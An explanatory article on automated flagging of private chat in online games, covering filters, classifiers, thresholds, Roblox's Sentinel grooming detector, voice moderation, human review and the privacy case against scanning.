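# Automated flagging of private chat in online games, and how human-reviewed AI moderation goes wrong

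## How a private message becomes a flag, a review and a penalty

Chat moderation in online games means enforcing rules on what players write and say to one another. The operator, the company that runs the game, does most of this work with software because people could not keep up with the volume. Roblox, a platform on which users build games and play each other's, carries an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or about 70,000 a second. Roblox (2025) estimates that moderating these by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators working around the clock. The software scans messages and flags some, and people review a small share of those flags. These reviewers can warn a player, take away chat, ban the account or contact the police.

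Cheat detection is separate from chat moderation, although it can also end in a ban. Anti-cheat software looks for unauthorised programs, such as bots that play for the user, and may run in the background on the player's device. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and Valorant, puts the two activities under separate headings in its privacy notice of April 2026. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, leaves sanctions for cheating out of its *DSA Transparency Report*, the account of moderation that European Union law requires. Counts of banned cheaters therefore don't measure how well an operator handles chat.

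The oldest chat filters compared each message with a list of banned words and patterns. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) recounts that these filters cost almost nothing to run but missed simple changes in spelling, such as "h*te" for "hate". Trained classifiers came next. A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to score how likely a message, a conversation or an account is to break a rule. Early classifiers counted words and letter sequences. Later ones use transformers, the neural-network design behind today's language models, which represent a word differently depending on the words around it. Roblox built its rule-based filter more than a decade ago and its first transformer filter around 2020. Riot used to judge chat after the fact, with a system described in PC Gamer's *League of Legends introduces automated 'player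 reform' system*. *Toxic League of Legends players to be automatically muted in chat* (Sacco, 2022) reported Riot's move to stopping "zero-tolerance language" during the match. By May 2023, Riot Games (2023) was crediting its machine-learning models with a more than fifteenfold improvement in detecting disruptive text, by its own measure. The newest filters use large language models, which can classify a message from a plain instruction, without any training on game chat. Large operators still usually run word lists, classifiers and human review together.

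### Kinds of chat, and who can read them

*Text Chat in Fortnite* (Epic Games, 2024) describes four kinds of text chat. Game chat is open to everyone on the same copy of an "island" (one of the game worlds inside Fortnite), or only to a team if the island's developer prefers. Party chat is for players who have grouped up to play together, and it ends when the party does. Direct messages are between two people on each other's friends list, and groups hold up to 16 friends and friends of friends. Messages in both last 30 days. The last three kinds are private in the sense that the sender knows and has chosen who will receive the message.

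The operator can usually read the message too, because chat passes through its servers. A readable copy exists there unless the game encrypts chat end to end, which means only the players' devices can decode it. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) reported that Roblox does not encrypt private chat, which lets it monitor and moderate the conversations. Riot records and stores voice and text chat. On a console, the platform may also have a copy. Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Privacy Policy* lists messages sent and received, "including their content", among the data it collects.

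Whether an operator scans the messages it can read depends on the channel and the players' ages. Epic runs automated reporting in all of Fortnite's game chat and in every text conversation that includes a player under 18, but turns it off in direct messages, parties and groups when all participants are adults. Riot seemed to give friends less leeway in the party chat it added to League of Legends in early 2023. Dot Esports' *LoL players learn the hard way that party chat is susceptible* reported that banter among friends there could bring a chat restriction if a stranger in the same match reported the player. The article relied on a Reddit post, and the outlet could not establish whether Riot intended the result.

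### From the keyboard to a score

In this invented example, Sam and Lee are sixteen-year-old friends who play a building game. Lee has spent a week on a wooden castle. Yesterday Lee flooded Sam's mine, and Sam now sends Lee a direct message: "I know where you live, I'm burning it down tonight." Sam means the castle. The example assumes that the game follows the rules Epic has published for Fortnite, because Epic describes in some detail what happens to a suspected threat.

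First, the operator's servers receive the ten words, along with the two accounts, the channel and the time. (Voice chat can work differently, as in Fortnite, which keeps the last five minutes on the player's own device and uploads them only if someone files a report.) The chat record does not include the game itself, meaning the castle, the flooded mine and yesterday's quarrel. An operator may well have this information somewhere, and Riot lists recorded gameplay and in-game actions among the data it collects, but a text classifier takes text as its input.

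Next, an automatic filter checks the message before delivery, which takes milliseconds. According to Roblox's help pages, Roblox filters chat by default both inside games and in Friends Chat, and only "trusted friends" can chat there unfiltered. Its filter blocks violent content and personal information and rewrites profanity into civil language. Epic replaced more than 32.6 million Fortnite messages with emojis between February 2024 and February 2025. Small studios don't have to build their own filter, because Microsoft offers game makers a ready-made one for text that covers more than 100 languages. Sam's message contains no swear word, slur, email address or card number, so Fortnite's filters, which target personal information and mature language, would probably let it pass. A filter like Roblox's might stop it. A wrong block at this stage does little harm, since Lee only misses a joke.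 In this example, the message goes through.

The classifier then scores the message. A common method converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and computes the score from the message's position relative to labelled examples. Sam's wording should score high as a threat because it combines a home, a fire and a time. The message is harmless because "it" refers to the castle, which the text never mentions. Lee's reply might clear this up, but a system that scores each message as it arrives will score Sam's before Lee replies.

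Some systems add up scores over a conversation or an account before they flag anything. According to Roblox (2025), its Sentinel system, which looks for grooming (gradually building a child's trust in order to exploit the child sexually), sends a case to a person when it finds a continued pattern, but not because of one "Where are you from?" Riot's tools compare a reported player's behaviour over time with patterns that Riot has graded by severity. In contrast, Roblox's ordinary chat filter appeared to judge messages one at a time in an audit described in Help Net Security's *Roblox chat moderation gets bypassed by leet speak and code words* (2026).

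Assessing messages together can make a run of harmless-looking lines suspicious, which helps detect grooming. In Sam's case, the same method could make the literal reading much less likely, because it would take in two years of friendly messages, quite a few of them about burning things. But an operator can hardly wait for a second arson threat before reacting to the first, so a detector for violent threats has to be able to flag a single message. The history then helps only if someone looks it up afterwards.

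### Threshold, precision and recall

A score has no effect until the operator sets a threshold above which the system raises a flag. A flag is an automated mark that sends a message, conversation or account for review or action. A false flag marks chat that broke no rule, and a miss is rule-breaking chat that the system did not flag. The table sorts 100 imaginary conversations, ten of which break a rule.

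| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | 8 (correct flags) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Breaks no rule | 4 (false flags) | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of actual violations that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Sam's message is one of the four incorrect flags.

Now suppose the operator lowers the threshold. The system might catch a ninth violation and also flag nine more innocent conversations. Recall rises to 90%, and precision falls to 9/22, or 41%. A higher threshold has the reverse effect. It would spare some players in Sam's position and let more real threats through, and no setting of the threshold escapes the exchange. Only a better classifier, or more information about each case, can improve both figures together. (Ten violations in a hundred is also far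 more than real chat contains, and rarity makes precision much harder to keep up.)

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen measured precision and recall on chat from Dota 2, a team battle game. A fast classifier trained on Wikipedia comments reached 93.8% precision and 61.2% recall, so it was nearly always right when it called a message toxic but missed more than a third of the toxic messages. Given only an instruction, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, had 62.8% precision and 84.4% recall, and GPT-4 did better on both, with 82.9% and 90.6%. Adding five labelled examples to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its recall to 93.8% but lowered its precision to 49.2%. The language models were tested on only 100 messages, 32 of them toxic, so a single toxic message changes recall by about three percentage points. Because the tests were small and the models are old, the figures are best read as an illustration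 of the trade-off between precision and recall, not as an estimate of what any operator achieves today.

Lowering the threshold is a policy choice, and some operators disclose which kind of error they would rather make. Roblox trains its systems to favour fewer misses, "erring on the side of removing anything that could include a policy violation", while also working to reduce false flags. That preference is defensible for a filter that only blanks out a message, but less so for a flag that can lead to someone losing their account.

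An operator can also set more than one threshold. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose a tiered system. A word list first removes the most blatant abuse. A fast classifier then allows any message it gives less than a 5% chance of being toxic, removes any message above 95% or marks it for a ban, and sends the rest to slower language models. People review only the messages that no model classifies with confidence. This saves a great deal of labour, but Sam's message may well be one that the software misclassifies with high confidence, and then nobody would look at it before the penalty.

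### Who acts on the flag

Every step up to the flag can run without a person. After that, companies differ in how much they automate. In the team shooter Valorant, Riot Games automatically restricts players' communication for between one day and a year. Riot's privacy notice describes software that assesses a player's behaviour and determines the consequences after another player has complained. Epic's classifiers reject some material outright, and other cases go to moderators. Microsoft's *Moderation and enforcement* page gives narrower examples of what its software may handle alone, such as known hateful words in a player's name or images that match known terrorist content. By contrast, in a pilot on SpellTable, a service for playing the card game Magic over webcam, software flags voice chat and people make every final decision, according to Wizards of the Coast's *SpellTable Voice Moderation*.

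Under Epic's rules, Sam's message goes to human reviewers. Since 29 November 2025, the date given in Epic Games' *Why did I receive a Text Reporting Update message notification in Fortnite*, software has automatically reported to Epic any suspected self-harm, child endangerment and "threats of real-world violence" in Fortnite text chat. If Sam and Lee had both been adults, the software would not have reported this direct message.

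The report joins a review queue, where flagged cases wait for a human reviewer. Epic trains its moderators to prioritise these queues, and a message with "tonight" in it presumably belongs near the front. What the reviewer can see on opening the case matters a good deal. *Chat reporting and moderation*, documentation from AccelByte, which supplies such tools to game studios, describes an administrator who can view the chat history between the two players as well as a snapshot. In Fortnite, a player who reports a direct message can attach any reportable message from the last 30 days. Epic Games' *Voice and Text Reporting in Fortnite* does not specify how much of the conversation an automated report includes.

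Several of the ways a reviewer might learn about the castle depend on a player having complained. Microsoft's reviewers may question the person who made the report. Roblox lets the reporting player capture the whole scene, including its objects, and mark the relevant part. But Lee understood the joke and so has not complained. When the recipient saw nothing wrong, an automated flag can therefore reach the reviewer with less context than a player's report would have.

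The reviewer must decide what "it" refers to, which is the one fact missing from the message. If Sam meant a pretend castle, the plan to burn it threatens nobody and the flag is false. If Sam meant Lee's real house, the flag is correct even if Sam was joking and nobody was in danger, because Epic Games tells players in its Community Rules on threats of harm, "don't make them, especially as a joke".

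### Penalty, appeal and reuse

In Fortnite part of the penalty comes before the answer. When a report contains a suspected violation of this gravity, moderators place a temporary communication ban on the account and pass the case to Epic's investigations team. If the investigators find no violation, they lift the ban, and Sam has lost some hours or days of chat. If they confirm one, Epic bans the account permanently and refers the matter to law enforcement. There is no milder outcome in between for this category. (Child sexual abuse material takes another route: Epic reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, or NCMEC, the US body that receives companies' reports of suspected child exploitation.)

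Other operators have more levels of penalty, though a threat can skip most of them. Riot Games lists warnings, delays before play, restrictions on features such as chat, and suspensions, and it warns that a serious enough first offence can lead to a permanent suspension. From patch 26.5, in 2026, threats of violence and hate speech in League of Legends chat lead to bans from the game itself, no longer only from chat. Riot's */dev* post on the change attributes the timing to the company's confidence in its detection models but gives no error rates for them. Riot plans to extend the policy to direct messages during 2026.

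Players can usually appeal a penalty. Epic allows one appeal for each eligible sanction, and a human moderator may uphold, lift or change it. Riot may first explain its decision to the player, who can then ask for a staff member to make the final decision if they still disagree. When software issued the penalty, the appeal may be the first time a person considers the case and the player's first chance to explain the context of the message.

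In the last stage, companies reuse decisions as training data. Epic uses its moderators' decisions to improve its models, and Riot's staff check some of the software's output against the underlying chat for the same purpose. When an appeal overturns a decision at Roblox, the company adds the example to its training data. Roblox also tests the quality of its labels by giving the same examples to several people, and it treats agreement below 80% as a sign that the policy or the training is confusing. It also checks reviewers against a "golden set" of examples hand-picked by its policy experts. Agreement is a weaker safeguard for a message like Sam's, because several reviewers who see the same ten words but not the castle can easily agree on the wrong answer. If a reviewer confirms the threat and Sam never appeals, the message may go back into the training data as a genuine threat, and the classifier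 would then tend to score similar jokes higher.

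## The case for automated flagging checked by people

Operators and child-protection bodies base their case mainly on grooming. They most want to prevent an adult from grooming a child for weeks unnoticed. They think software is needed to find such a case among billions of messages, and that a person must then judge it. They accept that the software will flag some innocent players, such as Sam, and expect a reviewer to notice.

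### Why operators don't wait for complaints

The 6.1 billion daily text messages are only part of the volume that rules out checking by hand, since Roblox also carries 1.1 million hours of voice a day, in dozens of languages. (Critics dispute whether anyone should check all this, and the argument from volume simply assumes the answer.)

An operator that lacks adequate moderation software may turn chat off. According to The National's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026), a Roblox manager told a police conference in Dubai that the company had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates and other countries, for adults as well as children, because it could not moderate Arabic well enough. For a company that reasons this way, the alternative to automated flagging is no chat at all, so flagging appears to be the more permissive option.

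The volume of chat alone would justify automated scanning for almost anything. Detecting grooming also requires looking at whole conversations, because the individual messages are so ordinary. The documentation for Roblox's *Sentinel* (2025), a grooming detector with public code, includes five sample messages from one user. The first two ask how the other person is and what they are doing today, and the next three ask for pictures, where the person lives and whether their parents are home. A list of banned words would catch none of them. The messages are alarming when read together, although a classmate who wants to come over after school could send much the same five.

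The explicit part of the crime may also happen somewhere the operator can't see. In S&P Global's *Roblox pushes lawmakers to coordinate child safety across platforms* (2026), Roblox's chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said that nearly every serious incident the company identifies involves a move to another platform, because offenders know that Roblox monitors chat and bars users from sending pictures in it. Roblox then has a record of only the friendly opening, so an operator that waited for a plainly illegal message would often never see one. This is a strong argument for early detection, but it also means analysts must judge a case on its most ambiguous part.

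On this view, user reports are a poor substitute for automated flagging. A child who thinks of the adult as a friend has no reason to report them, and fear or shame may stop other children from reporting. Kaufman said that Roblox's algorithms, without a user report, flag 75% of what the company sends to NCMEC. That fits the claim that much grooming goes unreported, but it doesn't show how much. Some of those children might have reported the adult later if the software hadn't flagged the chat first, and the percentage also rises whenever the software flags more, whether or not children have become more reluctant to report.

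Operators can also limit who talks to whom, as Roblox does with age bands. It told the British regulator Ofcom that since January 2026 every user has had to pass a facial age check before chatting. But Roblox still lets a user in the 13-to-15 band talk to people aged 9 to 17, and it exempts "trusted friends" from the bands. The age estimates for minors are off by 1.4 years on average, and the company concedes that people can get around the check by using someone else's account. Age bands should prevent many of the contacts that worry parents, but not contact with an older teenager within the permitted range or an adult whom a child has already accepted as a trusted friend.

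Supporters also say that automated flagging limits the intrusion on privacy, because a person reads only what the software flags. Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, argues in a factsheet on grooming that the technology can keep intrusion to a minimum and that robust human review ensures only criminal conversations reach the police. In the first half of 2025, Roblox's Sentinel system helped produce about 1,200 reports to NCMEC. If traffic held at 6.1 billion messages a day, that is roughly one report for every 900 million messages. In its announcement, Roblox did not give the number of conversations analysts opened to produce those reports, which is more relevant to privacy.

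These arguments rest on a judgement that missing a groomer is worse than flagging an innocent player. A missed groomer may seriously harm a child, while a false flag that an analyst dismisses takes a few minutes of work and lets a stranger read some private messages. If so, an operator should set a low threshold and tolerate many false flags, and Roblox says it built Sentinel to favour recall over precision. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* concludes that experts must therefore screen every suspicious case. This reasoning depends on analysts actually dismissing the false flags. If they tend to confirm whatever reaches them, a low threshold means punishing more innocent people.

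### Microsoft's earlier technique

Roblox had taken part in an earlier attempt to detect grooming automatically. It began in November 2018 at a hackathon at Microsoft's headquarters, whose participants included the chat companies Kik and The Meet Group and Microsoft's Xbox. Microsoft's *Detecting online child grooming for sexual purposes* describes the method, which analyzed stored text conversations. Hand-written text patterns each checked for one feature, such as a question about age, and returned a one or a zero. Algorithms combined these results with account details to estimate what the people were doing, how old they were and whether someone was trying to hide something. The result was a risk score, and each company chose its own threshold for sending a conversation to human moderators.

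Ratings in this scheme depended heavily on age. Microsoft's chart rated a plan to meet in person as a minor concern between two children, and as an imminent risk when an adult was posing as a child. If the software had only guessed the ages, the same plan was rated one level lower. The published description of Sentinel's scoring, by contrast, mentions only the text, so only the wording or the analyst can distinguish a predator from a classmate who wants to come over.

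Terre des Hommes cites an accuracy of 88% for Microsoft's tool before human review. Accuracy can mislead when an offence is rare. If the figure means the share of all conversations sorted correctly, a tool that never flagged anything would beat 88% on real chat, because nearly all real chat is innocent. If it means the share of flags that were right, then 12 flags in 100 were false. The technique is now mostly of historical interest. Microsoft (2020) has removed the text of its original announcement as out of date, but The Next Web (2020) quoted parts of it, including the passage on thresholds and human moderators.

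### How Sentinel reaches a flag

Roblox has used Sentinel since late 2024 and released its code in August 2025. Sentinel compares new messages with old ones, whereas Microsoft's technique required people to describe grooming in advance.

The comparison needs two collections of past chat, which Roblox calls indexes. One holds ordinary chat from users with no history of safety violations and a long record of good conduct. Roblox used its own players' chat for this, not general text, so that game slang would count as normal. The other holds snippets from conversations in which human moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment and on which Roblox had already acted. This violation index contained only 13,000 examples in the production system Roblox described in 2025. (Roblox's announcement calls the violation index "negative", while its code calls the same kind of example "positive".)

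Sentinel collects text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, the list of numbers described earlier. It then measures how close that list is to the examples in each index. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. "How are you?" lies closer to the ordinary index, while "Where are you from?" lies closer to the violation index because groomers often ask it.

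The message's score is probably the logarithm of the ratio of the two similarities, so equal similarities give 0. According to Roblox's documentation, any score above 0.1 leans towards the violation index. That threshold would be odd for a plain ratio, where equal similarities give 1. The later version of the documentation, Roblox's *Sentinel*, also lists a "log ratio" among the outputs.

Most messages resemble neither index much. According to Roblox's announcement, Sentinel filters these out, but according to the later documentation, the code sets their score to zero. The difference slightly affects the next step, because messages scored zero still count among the user's messages, unlike messages that are filtered out.

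Sentinel then looks at one user's recent scores together. An average would be the obvious summary, but a groomer who hides a few probing questions in a lot of talk about the game would have a low average. Roblox uses skewness instead, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is:

skewness = [(1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − m)³] / s³

In this formula, n is the number of scores, xᵢ is each score, m is their mean and s is their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Cubing each score's difference from the mean keeps its sign and magnifies large differences. One score far above the rest therefore raises the result sharply, while equal differences on opposite sides of the mean cancel out.

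Suppose Player A sends ten messages, nine of which score 0.1 and one 0.9. The mean is 0.18, so nine scores are 0.08 below it and one is 0.72 above it. The squared differences average 0.0576, so the standard deviation is 0.24. The cubed differences average 0.0369, and dividing by 0.24³, or 0.0138, gives a skewness of about 2.7. Player B's ten scores have the same mean, so the average can't be used to distinguish the two players, but B's scores are spread evenly on both sides of the mean, which gives a skewness of 0.

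| | Scores | Mean | Skewness | Mean of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | nine at 0.1, one at 0.9 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| Player B | 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Player C | five at 0.1, five at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |

Skewness also corrects for the number of messages a player sends. Someone who sends a hundred messages, ten of them at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, has ten times as many suspicious messages as Player A but the same skewness, 2.7. A system that only counted suspicious messages would keep flagging talkative children.

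The measure has weaknesses. Player C looks far worse than Player A, with half of all messages scoring 0.9, but has a skewness of 0 because the scores are balanced. Roblox presumably relies on its ordinary filters to catch anyone that blatant. A single stray message can also make a player's skewness misleadingly high. A player with one score of 0.9 and ninety-nine of 0.1 has a skewness of about 9.8, much higher than Player A's. Roblox says that one message is never enough for a flag, so the production system must apply a further condition that isn't in the public formula.

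The second version of the code, released in 2026, lets an operator choose among six ways of combining scores. One of them averages the highest few scores, which puts Player C on top (last column of the table). Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models* reports a test in which Roblox tried 324 configurations and raised ROC-AUC from 0.894 with the default settings to 0.996 with the best. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violating case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. The improvement suggests that tuning can improve considerably on the default settings, but the best of 324 configurations will usually perform better on the data used to pick it than on new chat.

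Sentinel flags a user when their scores align strongly with the violation index or when the skew of their scores is moving towards it. ROOST, an organisation for free safety software that Roblox helped to found, says Sentinel's second version can show a reviewer what triggered the flag, so the reviewer can tell whether it was a request for pictures or an innocent question about someone's home town.

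### The analysts

The people who review the cases Sentinel flags seldom handle ordinary chat complaints. Roblox describes them as trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. They investigate each case, and if they find a violation, Roblox can report it to NCMEC. Roblox also uses their decisions to update Sentinel's indexes and training data.

Diba Arjmandi leads Roblox's intelligence work on child exploitation. In *Webinar Recap* (2025), published by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting child abuse material, she explained that general moderation enforces clear rules, while intelligence work examines context, tone and intent and may detect dangers that no rule covers yet. She considers human review essential for borderline cases because emojis and slang change quickly, and her team can't assume it knows how children currently talk.

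This is the best version of human review that any game operator has described in public, but ordinary reports of insults and threats go to outsourced reviewers, who have different training and far more cases. Evidence that those reviewers rush or defer to the software would not show that a former FBI agent does the same with a grooming case, and the credentials of Sentinel's analysts are no reason to trust the review of a message like Sam's, which would go to someone else. Roblox's announcement omits the number of analysts and the time they spend on a case, so outsiders can judge even this group only by its job description.

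### Roblox's figures

Roblox credits Sentinel with 35% of the child-endangerment cases the company detected in the first half of 2025, many of them before anyone could file an abuse report. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* gives a newer figure, also from Roblox, of nearly 70% of the cases the company detected in the twelve months to 7 August 2026.

The jump from 35% to nearly 70% probably means Sentinel has become central to Roblox's child-safety work, but it does not show that Roblox now catches a larger share of groomers. Both percentages are shares of the cases Roblox detected, so they leave out groomers nobody noticed. Sentinel's share could also have risen because users sent fewer useful reports or Roblox lowered Sentinel's threshold.

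The early figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. If 1,200 reports made up 35% of cases, Roblox would have found about 3,400 cases in six months. Yet Hawley and Durbin (2026), the two US senators who opened an investigation into Roblox that August, put its reports to NCMEC at 65,381 for all of 2025, more than double the year before. Most of those reports may have come in the second half of the year, or a "case" and a "report" may be different units. Without Roblox's definitions, the percentages are hard to use for more than a rough sense of direction.

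The total is also ambiguous because more grooming, better detection and a lower threshold would each raise it. Hawley and Durbin cite it as a sign of danger on the platform, but a defender of Sentinel could cite it as a sign that detection works. Some of the reports were also of little use. Roblox (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in May that it had changed its reporting threshold to cut the "noise" of reports that police could not act on.

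The share of Sentinel's flags that the analysts reject would test the case for human review. A high share would mean that the software is imprecise and that the analysts are doing their job. A very low share could mean that the software is excellent or that the analysts agree with it too readily, and reviewing a sample of cases without seeing the flag could show which. Roblox's announcement and documentation for Sentinel include neither this figure nor any other false-flag rate for its use on Roblox. The company could calculate one, because the second version of the code includes tools that measure precision, recall and false positives on an operator's own labelled cases.

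Outsiders can supply only part of the missing information. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, an independent audit, appeared in May 2026, but the company holds the record of dismissed flags. The senators have asked Roblox for figures closer to that record. They want to know what percentage of the child exploitation reports it received in 2023, 2024 and 2025 were investigated by a human, and what percentage of the reported accounts it banned.

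### Flagging voice chat

Roblox does publish accuracy figures for some of its other tools, including its voice chat classifier. Roblox (2026) reports that the third version of this classifier, which it also gives away, catches 61% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags one in a hundred clips that break no rule. The share of flags that are wrong is a different figure, which also depends on how rare violations are. Neither figure can replace the missing one on Sentinel, because the voice classifier scores clips of up to fifteen seconds for things such as harassment and profanity.

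The best-documented use of voice flagging in a game is that of ToxMod, made by the Boston company Modulate, in the shooter Call of Duty. Modulate's chief executive, Mike Pappas, calls the method triage in *Hearing the Problem*, a New York University teaching case (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025). The software first monitors conversations, without recording or transcribing everything, for rough signs of trouble such as shouting, crying, a player going unusually quiet, or an unconnected adult drawing a child into a one-to-one conversation. It analyzes a conversation more closely only if it finds such signs. It then ranks the incidents by risk and passes them to the game company's staff, using a threshold based on each game's code of conduct.

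ToxMod analyses the sound directly because a transcript loses tone, and tone often separates friendly trash talk from abuse. If Sam had shouted the line about the castle while laughing, ToxMod could have taken the laughter into account, which a text classifier could not.

The teaching case describes an invented match in which an adult recruiter for a white supremacist group flatters a 13-year-old, then avoids the text filters by reading out an invitation to a private chat server. ToxMod weighs the age gap, the attempt to move the conversation off the platform and the increasingly extreme talk, and a moderator receives a recording and a transcript. The software restricts the recruiter's chat before the moderator has decided anything, so even in a scenario written to show the system at its best, part of the penalty comes before the review, as it does under Epic's rules for threats.

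Modulate and Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, reported good results, though both had an interest in a success. In the two-month trial, players' exposure to toxic speech fell by 25% to 33%, and retention was 28% higher in moderated voice chat than in unmoderated. After the wider launch, the number of players exposed to severe abuse fell by about half, although the summary of the same case places that drop in the trial period. These figures are evidence that players encountered less abuse and were more likely to keep playing, which matters to the many who avoid voice chat because of harassment. They don't show how many of the players who lost access to voice chat had done nothing wrong.

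Pappas says cost has held voice moderation back more than objections of principle have. He estimates that processing one hour of audio costs as much as processing millions of words or word fragments of text, and says studios wonder whether there is a cheaper way to solve the problem. He compares the software to a parent at a playground, who lets the children play and steps in at signs of danger. The comparison fits the triage design, in which most conversations never reach a moderator, but the software still has to process everyone's voice to find the conversations worth reviewing. Activision changed its terms to tell players that it may monitor what they say. Pappas told Olaizola Rosenblat that studios still raise concerns about eavesdropping, but these no longer stop them from buying.

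## The case against scanning private chat

Opponents of scanning think the harm begins before anything is flagged, when software goes through the messages of people nobody suspects, and that it would remain even if the software never made a mistake. They also don't accept that a false flag wastes only a few minutes of an analyst's time. Privacy lawyers, security researchers and campaigners developed this argument mostly with messaging apps in mind. Researchers who study players have added objections specific to games.

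### Searching people nobody suspects

Police normally need a reason to suspect someone who lives in a house before they search it, but an operator that scans private chat examines everyone's messages to find suspects. In *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a December 2026 article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, Stefan von Raumer, president of the German Bar Association, argues that mass surveillance without suspicion does not become compatible with the rule of law just because companies do it voluntarily. He would allow detection in private messages only when a judge orders it against an identified suspect, on concrete grounds, and only for abuse material that is already known.

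More than 600 scientists from 34 countries took a similar position in an open letter that week. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they compared scanning messages on a user's own device to putting a camera in every living room to catch domestic disputes. The comparison suits an encrypted messenger better than a game whose operator can already read the chat. Scanning game chat is probably closer to a café owner putting microphones on the tables. Most customers would object to that too, though perhaps fewer would if the café were full of young children without adults.

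Operators answer that no person reads a message unless the software flags it, so the dispute is over whether a software scan is itself a search. Mondaq's *Chat Control* recounts that the EU's data protection bodies warned in 2022 that general and indiscriminate access to the content of messages could damage the essence of the right to privacy. The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled against the indiscriminate storage of everyone's traffic and location data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Nobody would ever have looked at most of those records, so the court evidently thinks intrusion can start before a person reads anything. But the rulings concern stored records, not the scanning of content, and they arose from laws that made companies keep the data. A game company that scans its own chat on its own initiative is in a different position, at least until it passes a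 player's messages to the police.

Child-protection groups have a better reply. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images online, told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem. Her point is even stronger for grooming, because a judge can authorise a search only of someone already under suspicion, and a groomed child may never report anyone. Supporters of targeted searches need some other source of suspicion, and usually point to reports from users.

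### Party chat and role-play

Players in a party have chosen who they talk to, and many of them think of the channel as private. The operator's terms of service say otherwise, but agreeing to them hardly changes what players expect. *Assessing the Impact of Personality on Affective States from Video Game Communication* (2023), a study that inferred players' moods from their chat, sets a much stricter standard in its ethical statement: companies should ideally use chat data only if the player has actively opted in, and players should be able to see their chat logs and delete entries from them.

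Opt-in consent would suit research or advertising, but it can't work for detecting crime if both sides of the conversation must agree, because a groomer would decline. Letting the recipient or a parent turn on scanning for incoming messages would avoid this problem. The sender would still not have agreed, but anyone who sends a message already risks the recipient showing it to someone else.

Opponents also predict that people who know about the scanning will say less. The Elder Scrolls Online, a fantasy game with a large role-playing community, offers some evidence. In the autumn of 2024 its operator, ZeniMax Online Studios, suspended or banned some players over private chat that, by their account, nobody had reported. That December, 98 of 128 voters answered yes to a forum poll titled *Is AI Automatic Moderation Killing the RP Scene?* (Ruthless, 2024). One of them described a guild that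 had played only in private houses, guild chat and party chat. Its stories involved war and betrayal, so its characters often shouted at each other. The guild had moved all its role-play out of the game and stopped recruiting. Another player thought private messages needed no monitoring because "We're perfectly capable of reporting them."

The poll result of 98 out of 128 is weak evidence about players in general, because a forum poll with a leading question attracts people who are already annoyed. One dissenter, who had followed the affair from the start, wrote that the operator had removed the first warning within 48 hours and that big role-playing groups had seen no wrongful bans for a couple of months. By then ZeniMax had reversed most of what it called a small number of suspensions and bans, but the guild was still staying away. Where the chilling effect occurred, it outlasted the mistake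 that caused it, and an operator that counts only reversed penalties will miss it.

### From grave offences to minor ones

The same affair illustrates the worry that a tool built for grave offences will end up being used against minor ones. A ZeniMax community manager told players that the company meant its tools to find serious crimes, hate speech and extreme cases of harm, and that it did not want to punish consensual conversations. The company had nevertheless punished some. The game's director, Rich Lambert, said that the company had used the tool for a couple of years and attributed the extra penalties to changed processes and the training of new staff. If he is right, the tool came to be used more broadly without any change to the software. A company's promise about what its software is meant to detect therefore offers limited protection, because a reviewer who sees a conversation can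 punish anything else in it.

Some operators start scanning with a vague purpose. 80 Level's *Marvel Rivals Now Uses AI to Monitor Everything You Say* reported that the team shooter Marvel Rivals would penalise "inappropriate language" in voice chat without making clear what counted as inappropriate. Epic's published list of three grave categories for automatic reports in Fortnite answers the objection better, because players can at least check whether the list has grown. Opponents predict steps like Riot's plan to extend its bans for threats and hate speech to direct messages, although Riot would reply that a threat does the same damage there as in match chat.

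### What players told researchers

*Towards Ethical AI Moderation in Multiplayer Games*, a 2024 University of Melbourne paper by Sparrow, Galwey and colleagues, is the most careful study of players' views on the subject. It examines how players and industry professionals experience AI moderation and how companies could carry it out responsibly. The research included 26 in-depth interviews with members of both groups and four workshops, one of them a pilot, for participants ranging from experienced players to specialists in AI policy and ethics. In the workshops, participants invented metaphors for AI's role in moderation, then used worksheets to design their own systems, including the interface and main features.

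The researchers grouped participants' descriptions of AI moderation under four images. The first was an unreliable police force that enforces rules but often gets them wrong. The second was an uncaring judge whose reasoning and appeals were hard to follow. Participants disagreed on whether a judge without emotions would be more or less consistent than a human moderator. The third was an unscrupulous governor who imposes rules from above, perhaps against the players' interests. The fourth, more favorable image was an untiring assistant, useful to human moderators but unfit to make high-level decisions alone.

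Members of the team also wrote in The Conversation, in an article reprinted by Stuff (2024), that many players did not understand why they had been suspended or banned. Voice monitoring caused the most alarm about privacy, with one player asking, "My god, is that even legal?"

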